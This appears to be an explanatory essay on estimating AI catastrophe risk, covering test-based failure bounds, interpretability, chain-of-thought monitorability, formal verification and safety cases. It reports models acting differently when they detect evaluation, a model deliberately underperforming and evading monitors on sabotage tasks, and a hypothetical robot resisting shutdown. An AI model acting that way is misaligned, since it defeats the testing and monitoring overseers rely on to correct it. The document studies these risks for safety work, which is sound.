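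Ord and colleagues distinguish errors of theory, model and calculation. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory but left a lithium-7 reaction out of their model, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. A quantilizer could fail in the same way if developers built something that only resembled the design in the proof.

Ord and colleagues accept the objection that doubt about an argument can, in general, lower a risk estimate as well as raise it. But when a report puts a risk at one in a billion, almost any other figure is higher. The correction therefore matters most for very confident claims of safety, and hardly at all for an estimate such as 20%. They also apply the formula to their own method. Even if there were a 90% chance that the method was wrong and the report's one in a billion should stand, the overall estimate would still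 be about one in ten million.

A second argument for safety reduces the danger if it would still hold when the first fails. The later safety case for the Large Hadron Collider had three such arguments. Any black holes it produced should decay. If they didn't, they should still keep their electric charge, in which case cosmic rays would already have produced dangerous ones. If both claims were wrong, the long lives of dense stars showed that any black hole would grow too slowly to matter. For AI, *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) warns that different safety techniques may share failure modes. A second argument adds little protection if it rests on the same mistake as the first, as with the constraints in Loosemore's swarm.

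A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Safety cases commonly assume that developers have identified all the relevant failure modes, so a failure that nobody has identified could undermine them. For example, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) includes this claim and supports it with expert opinion. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) offers developers a checklist that includes considering failure modes beyond those that first come to mind. This is good advice, but following it cannot make developers certain that they have identified every relevant one.

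### Three designs compared

The formula makes it possible to compare designs that people understand to very different degrees. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Design | How the risk arises | Total risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| **Uncorrected maximiser** | Analysts have found a fatal flaw and nobody has repaired it | 90% |
| **Opaque design** | Nobody has found a flaw, and 20% is the best guess | 20% |
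| **Analysed design** | 0.01% if the safety argument is sound (90% likely), 20% if it is not | 2.009% |

The last total is 0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 20%. Loosemore would be right to prefer the opaque design to the uncorrected maximiser, but that would not make opaque designs the safest available, because the analysed design has about a tenth of the opaque one's risk.

Nearly all of the remaining 2% comes from the chance that the argument is unsound. If the analysts refined their estimate from 0.01% to 0.0001%, the total would fall only from 2.009% to 2.000%. If they instead checked the argument until they were 99% confident it was sound, the total would fall to about 0.2%.

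The order can change:

| Change to the example | Analysed design | Opaque design | Safer design |
|---|---|---|---|
| The argument is only 50% likely to be sound | 10% | 20% | Analysed |
| An unsound argument leaves a 90% risk | 9% | 20% | Analysed |
| Both of the above | 45% | 20% | Opaque |
| The opaque design's risk is only 1% | 2% | 1% | Opaque |

If a failed safety argument would leave the analysed design no worse than the opaque one, the analysed design is the safer choice however doubtful the argument is. A repaired maximiser may not meet that condition, because its risk may return to 90% if the repair fails. Given that possibility, it is safer than the opaque design only if its safety argument is more than 78% likely to be sound. The failed repairs to the cauldron robot show how hard that could be to achieve.

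### Where an estimate for an opaque design could come from

The 20% is the least well-supported number in the comparison, because by definition nobody can derive it from the design. One could estimate it from how similar systems have turned out, but people disagree about what counts as similar. Loosemore compared his swarm to human minds, whereas a critic compared it to a market economy.

*Why They Disagree* (2025) describes a similar disagreement between two AI researchers. Yann LeCun compares AI to the turbojet, which engineers made safe through repeated improvement. Roman Yampolskiy compares permanently safe AI to a perpetual motion machine. He says such AI would require the most complex software ever written to remain free of bugs for a century or more.

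Part of this disagreement may be about the time span considered. A system with a 2% chance of disaster each year has a 98% chance of getting through its first year but only a 13% chance of getting through a century. LeCun and Yampolskiy could accept the same annual figure and still appear to disagree completely.

Another method is to divide the question into parts. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, list four ways in which humanity might survive. Scientific barriers could stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity could ban the research. If powerful AI arrives anyway, its goals might not lead it to destroy us, or people might reliably detect and disable any system whose goals would. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. Suppose one person gives each a 50% chance of failing, given that the earlier ones have failed, and another gives each 90%.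 The first person then puts the chance that humanity is destroyed at about 6% and the second at about 66%, because multiplying the four estimates magnifies the disagreement.

The philosopher Leonard Dung objected that this list may leave out other ways to survive, so the method can give only an upper limit on the risk. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne replied with the example of a friend who might skip a party. You can estimate the chance fairly well from an incomplete list of reasons, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter, because you know why people usually skip parties. This defence is reasonable where people understand the causes, but it works badly for an opaque design because nobody knows what usually makes one fail. An incomplete list of ways to fail also makes the design look safer than it is, which is the opposite of the error Dung described.

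The starting assumption may also matter, because either side can choose one that makes the other prove its case. Vredenburgh, another philosopher who responded to *AI Survival Stories*, observes that people in these debates usually start by assuming that humanity survives and then look for ways that could go wrong. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne instead start by assuming that humanity is destroyed and look for ways it could survive.

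With an analysable design, evidence can bring people with different starting points closer together. Suppose one person thinks there is a 5% chance of a fatal flaw and another thinks there is a 90% chance. Three independent searches then find nothing. If each search had an 80% chance of finding a flaw that existed, their estimates should fall to 0.04% and 7%. If each had only a 10% chance, their estimates should fall to 4% and 87%, so they can reasonably still disagree after three weak searches.

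People who must make a decision still need a numerical estimate of the risk. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that the engineers who worried about the space shuttle Challenger also had no large statistical trials, and that rough expert judgements are unavoidable when doing nothing is one of the options. A developer who refuses to estimate the opaque design's risk but builds it anyway has in practice treated that risk as low enough.

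### Whether an unknown probability deserves an extra penalty

Some people would count the 20% as worse than an ordinary 20% because it is so poorly founded. The classic evidence for this attitude is a choice between two urns that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. Futility Closet's *The Ellsberg Paradox* (2016) gives a version with a $100 prize for correctly betting on the colour of a ball drawn from either urn. The first urn holds equal numbers of black and white balls, and the second holds them in unknown proportions. Most people don't mind which colour they bet on but prefer the first urn either way, a preference economists call ambiguity aversion. No belief about the second urn justifies this preference, since that urn would have to be less than half black and also less than half white.

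Siniscalchi's *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* describes another of Ellsberg's examples. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are green or blue in unknown proportions. People typically prefer a bet that pays $10 for red to one that pays $10 for green. If both bets also pay $10 for blue, people typically switch to the green-or-blue bet, because they know that 60 balls would win. Adding the same prize to both bets reverses their preference, which would never happen with an expected utility maximiser.

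Ellsberg described some of the people who kept to their choices after reflection as "not only sophisticated but reasonable" (quoted in Szpiro 2019). One rule that fits their behaviour is to judge each option by the worst probability that seems plausible. If the opaque design's risk could be anything from 5% to 35%, someone following this rule would treat it as 35%.

Such caution has some merit. If a stranger filled the second urn and profits when you lose, you have reason to suspect its contents. Similarly, a company that promotes an opaque design can choose which results to publish. But this is a reason to raise the estimated probability of failure. Someone who raises it from 20% to 30% because of biased evidence, and then adds a penalty for ambiguity, may be counting the same worry twice.

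The worst-case rule can also lead to absurd choices. Suppose the opaque design's risk could be anything from 5% to 95%, and the maximiser's is known to be 90%. A developer following the rule would choose the maximiser, although its risk is near the top of the opaque design's range. The developer could avoid this by also giving some weight to the average risk, but would then have to decide how much.

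Uncertainty about a design's risk can even be an advantage if there is time to learn more. *Decision under Uncertainty survey* (2019) notes that beliefs about the two urns may differ in how much further observations would change them. Suppose one design has a known risk of 20%, and another has a risk that is equally likely to be 0% or 40%. If developers could safely find out which before deployment, they would use the second design when its risk was 0% and the first otherwise, for an average risk of 10%. If they could find out only by deploying it, both designs would have a 20% risk. So a fixed penalty for ambiguity seems mistaken. The comparison should depend on whether the risk estimate is honest and whether anyone can improve it before a mistake becomes permanent.

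### Repairing or avoiding a known flaw

People can act on a flaw once they know about it. Suppose two designs each have a 30% risk of catastrophe. In one, all of the risk comes from a single known flaw, and engineers have a repair that works 80% of the time. The repair lowers that design's risk to 6%, while the other's stays at 30%. Developers can also avoid a flaw without removing it, as when the hospital's designers reserved 20 units for staff, or decide not to build the design. Nobody has to deploy the uncorrected maximiser, so being safer than it is a very low standard.

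Repairs can introduce new flaws, and a designer who keeps patching until the reviewers give up may be left with the flaws that those reviewers are bad at finding. Schneier had this worry about his client, but he still thought that most good cryptographic systems came from the same cycle of breaking and fixing. His example was IPSec, an internet security standard that its designers developed in public while many outsiders attacked it. So a repair is worth more when many independent critics examine the result, and the 80% figure should be based on how earlier repairs fared, not on the engineers' confidence.

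### The doomed climber

So far, this comparison has assumed that a catastrophe is equally bad whichever design causes it. But people who trust a design may build a more powerful version of it, which could do more damage when it fails. In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) turn this worry into an argument against AI safety measures. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't prevent the fall but will let her climb higher first, so it would be kinder to refuse.

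The argument needs three factual premises: that AI will eventually have a serious safety failure, that the failure will probably be worse if the AI is more powerful, and that safety measures will delay it until the AI is more powerful. A simple model shows how these combine. Suppose a failure in the first year does one unit of damage, the damage doubles with each year that passes without a failure, and the chance of failure is $p$ each year. The expected damage from the first failure is

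$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} p\,(1-p)^{n-1}\,2^{n-1} = \frac{p}{2p-1} \qquad \text{for } p > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The sum is 1.33 units if the chance of failure each year is 80%. A safety measure that lowers the chance to 60% raises the sum to 3 units. If the chance is 50% or lower, the sum grows without limit.

The same reasoning could reverse the order of the three designs. If developers distrust an opaque system and keep it weak, its 20% risk may be of a small disaster. If they trust the analysed system and make it so powerful that its failure would do more than about ten times as much harm, its 2% risk produces more expected harm.

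One reply is that safety could improve faster than power grows. If the yearly chance of failure started at 10% and fell tenfold each year, the expected damage in the model would be only about 0.12 units, and the chance that a failure ever happened would be about 11%. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne doubt that safety could keep improving this way, because every safety mechanism depends on fallible people and equipment. Their doubt matters in the model, because if the yearly chance never fell below 0.1%, the expected damage would again grow without limit. But real damage may have a maximum, and they concede in a footnote that their argument would then apply only up to the point at which a failure would do that much damage. If both designs would kill everyone when they fail, the one less likely to fail is better.

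Some measures also reduce the damage from a failure. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne give the example of handles fixed to the cliff, which help the climber go higher but also let her slow her fall, and they accept that such handles could be a great idea. Analysis might work the same way if it helped developers decide which powers to withhold from a system, as well as whether to trust it.

Accidents involving weak and unreliable systems could also warn people in time. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne suggest using accidents to win support for a ban on dangerous research. Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, object that companies could present a small accident as a technical glitch, while a very large one might come too late. They also doubt that it is right to let people come to harm for the sake of a ban that may never happen. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that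 they propose using accidents, not causing or allowing them. But a system might behave well until it was powerful enough to do serious harm, leaving no small accident to learn from.

Readers of a forum post about the climber argument had simpler objections. One asked whether it assumes its conclusion, which is a fair question about the premise that failure is certain. Another complained that it overlooks pausing, the safety measure many people in the field want, which would correspond to the climber coming down. Analysis can support that choice too, and people have found more reasons to stop than to continue in the theory of maximisers.

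A third reader noted that people seem to be rushing ahead even without any promising way to make AI safe. This is probably the best reply to the version of the argument about opaque designs, which works only if people keep systems weak when they do not understand them. The leading systems of 2026 are opaque, and developers have kept making them more powerful. If developers will build equally powerful systems whether or not they understand them, refusing to analyse those systems does not make failures less harmful.

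## What testing, inspection and proof can add

Developers who build opaque systems can still gather evidence about them. They can run a system many times and count its failures, examine what goes on inside it, or try to prove that it will never do certain things. Testing requires only a system that runs, so it suits opaque designs best. Inspection requires parts whose roles people can interpret. Proof requires an exact description of what the system may do and of its surroundings.

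### How much a clean test record shows

Suppose a system fails on a fraction $p$ of its tasks, and testers try $n$ tasks independently of one another. The chance that all of them go well is $(1-p)^n$. To get an upper bound on $p$, testers look for the failure rate at which a clean record would be only 5% likely:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If $n$ trials all go well, testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Testers therefore need 3,000 clean trials to show that the rate is below 0.1%, and three million to show that it is below one in a million. A single failure raises the bound to about $4.7/n$, so testers would then need about 4,700 trials in all to show a rate below 0.1%.

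The formula doesn't depend on the system's design, so it applies equally to a maximiser, a swarm and a neural network. That makes testing attractive to people like Goertzel, who expected any capable system to be partly unpredictable. But ruling out rare failures takes many trials. A service that handles ten million tasks a day could pass 3,000 tests and still fail almost 10,000 times a day. If each test takes an hour, three million tests need 342 years of running time, which a thousand copies could complete in about four months. If each test takes a week, the thousand copies would need 57 years.

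The trials must also be independent. Suppose 3,000 tests are small variations on 30 situations, and the system treats all variations of a situation alike. Then the testers have in effect run only 30 trials, and the bound is 10%.

Testers can find rare failures sooner by deliberately attacking the system (red-teaming) than by sampling inputs at random. If one input in ten million triggers a failure, random sampling needs about 30 million trials for a 95% chance of hitting it, but a tester who guesses what kind of input to try might find it in an afternoon. If red-teamers find nothing, however, their result doesn't give a failure rate. How strongly it suggests that the system is safe depends on how likely they were to find a flaw if one existed.

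### Use that differs from the tests

The bound also holds only if the tests are a fair sample of the tasks the system will meet in use. Suppose a system's failure rate is below one in a million on tasks like those in the tests. If one real task in a thousand is of a new kind, and the system fails on a tenth of those, its overall failure rate is about one in 10,000, a hundred times the bound. More tests of the old kind would not reveal this. The hospital's designers would have made this mistake if they had tested only an agent that could move 20 units.

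OpenAI met a problem of this kind with a model it had trained to work on long tasks. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that limited use by the company's own staff revealed new failures that its existing evaluations had missed. Long-running models are persistent, which gives them more opportunities to take unwanted actions. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures and began monitoring the model's whole course of action before it restored limited access.

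This is roughly the cycle of experiment and repair Goertzel wanted. It works if early failures are mild enough to learn from. Each round adds tests only for kinds of failure people have already seen.

### Systems that can tell they are being tested

Tests can also be unrepresentative because the system recognises them, which researchers call evaluation awareness. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, found that the rate at which a model's written reasoning referred to being evaluated rose from 2% to 20.6% over one experimental training run. They also found evidence that this belief affects behaviour. Models took fewer covert actions, such as withholding important information, when they thought they were being evaluated.

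The effect on the bound depends on how many tests the system recognises, and which ones. Suppose it behaves perfectly in every test it recognises, so those tests are uninformative. If it recognises a random 20.6% of 3,000 tests, 2,382 informative tests remain, and the bound rises only from 0.1% to 0.13%. If it recognises 99%, 30 remain and the bound rises to 10%.

The recognised tests are probably not a random selection. If they were, a figure of 20.6% would be fairly harmless. A test of whether a system will seize an unusual opportunity has to contain one, and an unusual opportunity is a clue that the situation is artificial, so the tests that matter most may be the easiest to recognise. A count based on written reasoning also misses any case in which the model recognises the test without writing that it has.

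Developers can make tests harder for a model to recognise by basing them on real work. OpenAI did this with GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a simulation with more than 54,000 tasks from internal use of Codex, its coding agent. Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is better evidence than invented scenarios would give, but it shows an improvement over an earlier model and does not set an upper limit on how often rare failures happen.

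According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 tell developers to track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and to set thresholds that block further progress in training. This is sensible, but a threshold is only as reliable as the measurement behind it, so developers also have reason to look inside the system.

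### Transparent and black-box methods in 2013

The hope that inspection could supply what testing lacks predates today's systems. MIRI's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (Luke Muehlhauser, 2013) describes what he considered a common view. Testers can learn something from a black box, a system they know only by its inputs and outputs, but they have more ways to check its reliability if they can also understand how it works.

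Muehlhauser compared three families of methods. In logic-based systems, programmers usually write the system's knowledge by hand, as statements with precise meanings that others can examine for mistakes. In machine learning, an auditor may be able to follow a decision tree, which reaches its answer through a series of explicit questions, but not the unlabelled numbers of a neural network. Evolutionary algorithms, which mutate and recombine candidate programs and keep the ones that score well, tend to produce long programs full of irrelevant parts.

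He also reported that the most capable methods tended to be the least transparent. He saw an opportunity for people who wanted safe AI to invest disproportionately in transparent methods and in making opaque ones easier to understand. Since then, developers have built their leading systems from neural networks, so making opaque methods easier to understand now matters more.

Muehlhauser doubted parts of this common view himself. For example, a logical system with 200 rules might be easier to understand than a network of probabilities with 200 nodes, but he was unsure whether that would still be true with 100,000 of each. People can at least query the network for the probability of a statement, which they cannot necessarily do with the rules.

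The doubt seems justified. In a system with 200 rules, 19,900 pairs of rules might interact, and a reviewer who spent one second on each pair would finish in under six hours. With 100,000 rules there are about five billion pairs, which would take 158 years, and some faults arise only when three or more rules interact. This weakens the contrast between Loosemore's Canonical Logical AI and his swarms, because a large enough logical system would also be opaque, even if every line were readable.

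Muehlhauser also asked how much of a system's transparency comes from the system itself and how much from the tools people use to inspect it. He mentions Iran Air Flight 655, which US forces shot down in 1988 partly because a warship's missile system had an unclear interface. If better tools can make the same system easier to understand, then opacity depends partly on the current state of research, and people may later be able to analyse a design that nobody can analyse today.

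### Reading a network's internals

Muehlhauser described two early tools for examining neural networks. Researchers could try to extract human-readable rules from a network, or find the inputs that most strongly activate one of its nodes. More recently, researchers have looked for patterns of activity across many nodes, because a single node often responds to several unrelated things. When they think a pattern stands for a concept, they can suppress or strengthen the pattern and see whether the output changes accordingly.

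Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* to study Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When writing rhyming verse, the model activated possible rhyme words before it began the line. If the researchers suppressed the word it had selected, it wrote a line ending in a different rhyme. When it added two numbers, one part of the network estimated the size of the answer and another worked out the last digit. Yet when asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school.

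These results bear on whether trained networks maximise anything. Choosing a rhyme in advance is planning towards an outcome, and the model learned to do it without anyone programming it to, though this is far from scoring every possible outcome and picking the best. An observer who had only the finished poem could not have told planning from luck. The arithmetic example shows that a model can describe its own workings incorrectly even when it has no apparent reason to hide anything.

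However, the researchers say that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. An explanation of one prompt may not hold for the next, and the name that researchers give a pattern is a hypothesis about what it does. Finding a harmful plan inside a network would be important, but researchers who find none may have looked on the wrong prompts or failed to recognise it. This sort of inspection can reveal how a particular mechanism works, but it does not yet let anyone derive a whole system's behaviour before it runs.

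### Reading what a model writes

Many current models write out their reasoning, which researchers call a chain of thought, before they act or answer. People can inspect this text much more easily than a model's internal numbers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. For instance, a model that writes down its intention to cheat is more monitorable than one that leaves it out.

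Researchers knew early that this source of evidence might not last. According to Gizmodo, a mid-2025 paper co-authored by several OpenAI researchers called the chain of thought valuable but "fragile". The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's September 2026 documentation for the model, which describes a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with previous models, across most output lengths.

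OpenAI says in its safety overview that Astra can control its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being caught, and it sometimes escaped detection on certain sabotage tasks. The company saw no evidence that the model hid messages inside ordinary-looking text. It stresses that these findings come largely from tests where people told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks security and safety restrictions less often than Sol overall.

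The newer model did better in tests of behaviour but became harder to monitor, and the second result could partly explain the first. A monitor would raise about half as many flags if the model misbehaved half as often, but also if the model misbehaved as often as before and the monitor missed half the cases. OpenAI's monitors also see actions, which a model cannot leave out as easily as a remark, so the improvement may well be real. Still, developers need to measure separately how much their monitors miss before they can interpret a fall in flags.

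Staff could easily overlook a decline in a monitor's detection rate. Suppose an agent takes a million actions, of which 100 are harmful. The monitor catches 95% of the harmful actions and raises a false alarm on 1% of the rest. It raises 10,094 alarms, of which fewer than one in a hundred is genuine. If its detection rate falls to 50%, it misses 50 harmful actions instead of 5, but the total number of alarms falls only to 10,049. Staff who watched the number of alarms would not notice the change. Tests with known cases of misbehaviour, like those OpenAI ran on Astra, can reveal it.

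Developers' design choices affect how easily people can monitor a model. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra's use of looped transformers alarmed several safety experts. These networks pass their intermediate results through the same layers repeatedly, so more of the work can happen in numbers before the model writes anything. The experts feared that other companies would copy and extend the technique until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all, though they did not claim that it necessarily made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, urged Astra's developer to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

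OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* later proposed something similar. It says that models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. It suggests that companies agree on capability thresholds, and that the criteria for going beyond the first one should focus on monitorability. Opacity would then be a reason to stop even when nobody had found a failure mode. That seems right, since OpenAI concedes in its overview that it needs ways to audit models beyond reading their chains of thought.

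### What a proof would have to cover

Proof could in principle cover cases that no tester thought of. Engineers already use formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets a written specification. MIRI's examples include flight control systems, pacemakers and operating system kernels. It also mentions a faulty chip that cost Intel $500 million and made hardware companies take the method seriously. Engineers usually verify only the critical portions of a system. In one well-known project, they applied formal techniques to about a tenth of the system.

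Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a way to extend this to advanced AI. Omohundro is one of the co-authors. Their approach has three parts, which the hospital can illustrate:

| Part | What it does | In the hospital | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **World model** | Describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world | Each unit spent on staff pays for one more nurse | There are no more nurses to hire |
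| **Specification** | States which effects are acceptable | Staff always get at least 20 units | 20 units are too few, or patients also need medicines |
| **Verifier** | Checks a proof that the AI meets the specification, if the world model is accurate | Confirms that no permitted plan leaves staff with less than 20 | A bug lets a faulty proof through |

The verifier is the easiest part to trust, because a program that checks proofs can be short, many people can examine it, and it doesn't have to find the proofs itself. Suppose the world model is 90% likely to be adequate, the specification 95% and the verifier 99.99%, each independently of the others. The guarantee is then about 85.5% likely to hold, and a perfect verifier would add less than a hundredth of a percentage point. Nearly all the doubt is about whether the world model matches the hospital and the specification matches what its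 patients need.

John Fox, a researcher whom Muehlhauser quotes, wrote in 1993 that a formal guarantee is only as good as the specifier's ability to anticipate conditions and hazards. Every real system is open to its surroundings to some extent, and unpredictable events will occur there. Designers can partly allow for this by listing several possible worlds and requiring the proof for any plan to hold in all of them. But the longer the list, the fewer useful plans will pass, and the list may still leave out the actual one.

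Even so, the AI that proposes a plan can be opaque, a maximiser or both, because the verifier checks the plan and its proof without relying on how the AI found them. An analysable check around an opaque agent could then support a stronger safety claim than anybody can make about the agent alone, a possibility that the comparison between maximisers and swarms leaves out. The claim would cover only what passes through the check, so it would fail if the agent had some other way to act.

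The approach looks most practical for narrow jobs, such as controlling a machine whose physics engineers already understand. For an assistant that talks to millions of people, nobody has a world model that could predict which conversations will do harm. In 2024 Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency launched a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI to develop tools of this kind. No such guarantee covers the leading general-purpose systems of 2026. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* acknowledges that it is difficult to make safety arguments for AI as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because of "the emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability".

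### Whether knowing the goal is enough

Roman Yampolskiy argues in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) that, even with better tools, people can never precisely and consistently predict the actions of a system smarter than they are, even if they know its goals. His proof is by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be just as intelligent. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so nobody can accurately predict its decisions.

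The argument holds for someone who would have to predict every decision by thought alone, but it does not rule out predicting some decisions. A weak chess player can predict a grandmaster's move when only one move is legal. People can also predict what a program will do by running a copy of it, although that is testing, not analysis.

Yampolskiy also cites Rice's theorem, that no general method can decide for every program whether it will show a given non-trivial behaviour. People can still prove things about particular programs. A verifier can accept only systems that come with a valid proof, though it will then reject some that would have been safe.

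He accepts, as Yudkowsky did with his chess example, that people can often predict an outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it. Other writers he quotes go further. Nick Bostrom expected that we could predict much about a future with superintelligence by working out which values its makers would have. Michael Nielsen pointed out that the laws of physics rule out some possibilities.

Predicting an agent's goal without predicting its steps is enough in chess, because every legal move is harmless and only the result counts. Outside games, the steps matter a great deal. Yampolskiy writes that infinitely many paths lead to every desirable state of the world, and that most of them are unsafe. For example, someone could correctly predict that the cauldron robot will fill the cauldron without foreseeing the flood.

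Knowing an agent's goal is therefore more useful for revealing danger than for establishing safety. Omohundro could predict that a chess robot would have reason to resist shutdown without knowing how it would resist, which is enough for a warning. Certifying the robot as safe requires ruling out every harmful path to its goal. Certifiers can try to do this without predicting which path it will take, by proving that everything it can do stays within certain limits. The quantilizer's bound on harm and the hospital's 20 units for staff both work this way, and Yampolskiy's argument doesn't apply to either.

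The same distinction offers some hope for opaque designs. Yampolskiy cites Israeli and Goldenfeld, who found that the large-scale behaviour of some physical processes is predictable even though nobody can predict their details without simulating every step. If Loosemore's swarms are stable, somebody might eventually prove it at the large scale without tracing each element. Until then, their stability is a conjecture about a class of systems, and the successful cases in physics do not show that it is true.

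Yampolskiy concludes that AI can never be 100% safe, but that people can still make it safer. Few engineers would claim that a bridge is 100% safe, so the practical questions are how much risk remains and how good the evidence for that estimate is.

### Combining the evidence in a safety case

Developers can bring the three kinds of evidence together in a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace such cases to older safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines a system as "safe enough" if it does not pose unacceptable risk, so somebody must still decide what risk is acceptable. *Safety Cases* (2024) describes a procedure in which developers specify the unacceptable outcomes, then argue that no part of the system, and no interaction between parts, is likely to cause one. They set out their claims in a flow chart, and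 can give each claim a probability and combine the probabilities into an overall estimate of risk.

A training run can harm people outside the company only if the model attempts something dangerous, its container fails, and the monitors miss the attempt until it is too late. Suppose developers put these chances at 1 in 100, 1 in 20 and 1 in 10, each given that the earlier steps have happened. The risk is then 1 in 20,000 per run. Developers would estimate the first chance mainly by testing the model, and the third mainly by checking whether the monitors catch known cases. Proof could help most with the container, because it is ordinary software and developers can specify what must never happen.

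But one cause can defeat several safeguards, as with the swarm's constraints. A more capable model may recognise more tests, find more gaps in its container and reveal less in its reasoning. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a model is capable and badly motivated enough to get past every safeguard, the total risk is about 1 in 950, roughly 21 times the first estimate.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed applying this method to the reinforcement learning stage of training. Developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", so the documents it has in mind for now would be less rigorous than those for a reactor.

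Under the guidelines, as The Indian Express describes them, developers should avoid rewarding models for exploiting flaws in a task, and should test the model's containment by attacking it with versions of the model from the same run. The automated graders that assign rewards should not have access to the model's step-by-step reasoning, because the model could learn to write whatever earns a high score. Developers should also keep records that nobody can alter and run live monitors that catch nearly all misaligned actions. A serious alert would reach somebody on call and pause the run before it did harm.

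These measures reinforce one another, as separate tests would not. Hiding the reasoning from graders protects the evidence that monitors need, and permanent records let investigators later find which estimate was wrong. But a monitor that catches nearly everything will also raise many false alarms, and staff may become slow to respond. The affected run should therefore pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report on the proposal.

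In the process the same report describes, several senior managers would review the argument, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them could veto the run. The managers responsible for the run would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. Letting any one reviewer veto the run helps protect against group pressure, but the reviewers all work for the company that wants the run to go ahead. Outside reviewers would have less reason to accept an optimistic estimate and might notice failure modes that the company's methods tend to miss.

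The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, and a safety case for that stage does not carry over to a model in public use. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before release. The company relies heavily on containment and monitoring during research, when it is least sure how a model will behave. Once people use the model for real work, it needs access to their files and the internet, so the company depends more on the model's own behaviour and on controls in the surrounding system. The evidence about that behaviour comes largely from tests, so evaluation awareness becomes a greater problem at the same time as containment offers less protection.

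## What trained AI systems have shown

Today's leading models are a test of these arguments, because they are opaque and nobody designed them as utility maximisers. If they still fail by persistently pursuing a wrong goal, the predictions about maximisers apply to more kinds of system than Loosemore thought. If they mostly fail in other ways, a developer who guards only against maximisers will miss many failures. Whether anyone predicted the failures also gives some idea of how much of an opaque system's risk is unknown.

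### A wrong goal or a hot mess

In a 2023 essay, the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein doubted the assumption, made in stories about dangerous maximisers, that a very intelligent machine will also be very single-minded. Humans are apparently the most intelligent creatures, yet their goals conflict and change, and they often sabotage themselves. He called them a "hot mess" and proposed that the more intelligent an agent is, the less its behaviour tends to fit any one goal.

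Sohl-Dickstein surveyed a small group of scientists to test the idea that more intelligent entities are less single-minded. Four of them listed 60 AI models, living creatures, well-known people and institutions. Five people ranked the list by intelligence, and six ranked it by single-mindedness, meaning how well a single fixed goal could explain each entry's behaviour. Within each category, entries ranked as more intelligent were generally ranked as less single-minded. Sohl-Dickstein treated this as a pilot study because the rankers had similar backgrounds and disagreed widely about single-mindedness. They may also have mistaken behaviour they did not understand for behaviour without a purpose. He suggested that a crow might be as single-minded as a sea anemone, but that people understand fewer of the crow's actions.

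He later joined a team that measured AI models directly. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked how much of a model's error comes from consistently doing the wrong thing and how much comes from doing different things on different attempts.

### How the study splits errors

The researchers run the same model on the same task many times. Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the correct one. Variance is how much the individual runs differ from that average. The two add up to the total error, and incoherence is the share of it that varies from run to run:

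$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}, \qquad \text{Incoherence} = \frac{\text{Variance}}{\text{Error}}$$

For programming tasks, the researchers score each automatic test of the model's code 1 if the code passes and 0 if it fails. If the code passes a test in a fraction $p$ of the runs, the error on that test is $1-p$, which is the sum of a squared bias of $(1-p)^2$ and a variance of $p(1-p)$.

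Suppose two systems each fail 40% of their tests. The first fails the same 40 out of 100 tests on every run, so its variance and incoherence are both 0. The second fails each test at random 40% of the time. Its squared bias is 0.4² = 0.16, its variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and its incoherence is 0.24/0.40 = 0.6. Trying again would help only with the second system, but the failure rates alone don't show this difference.

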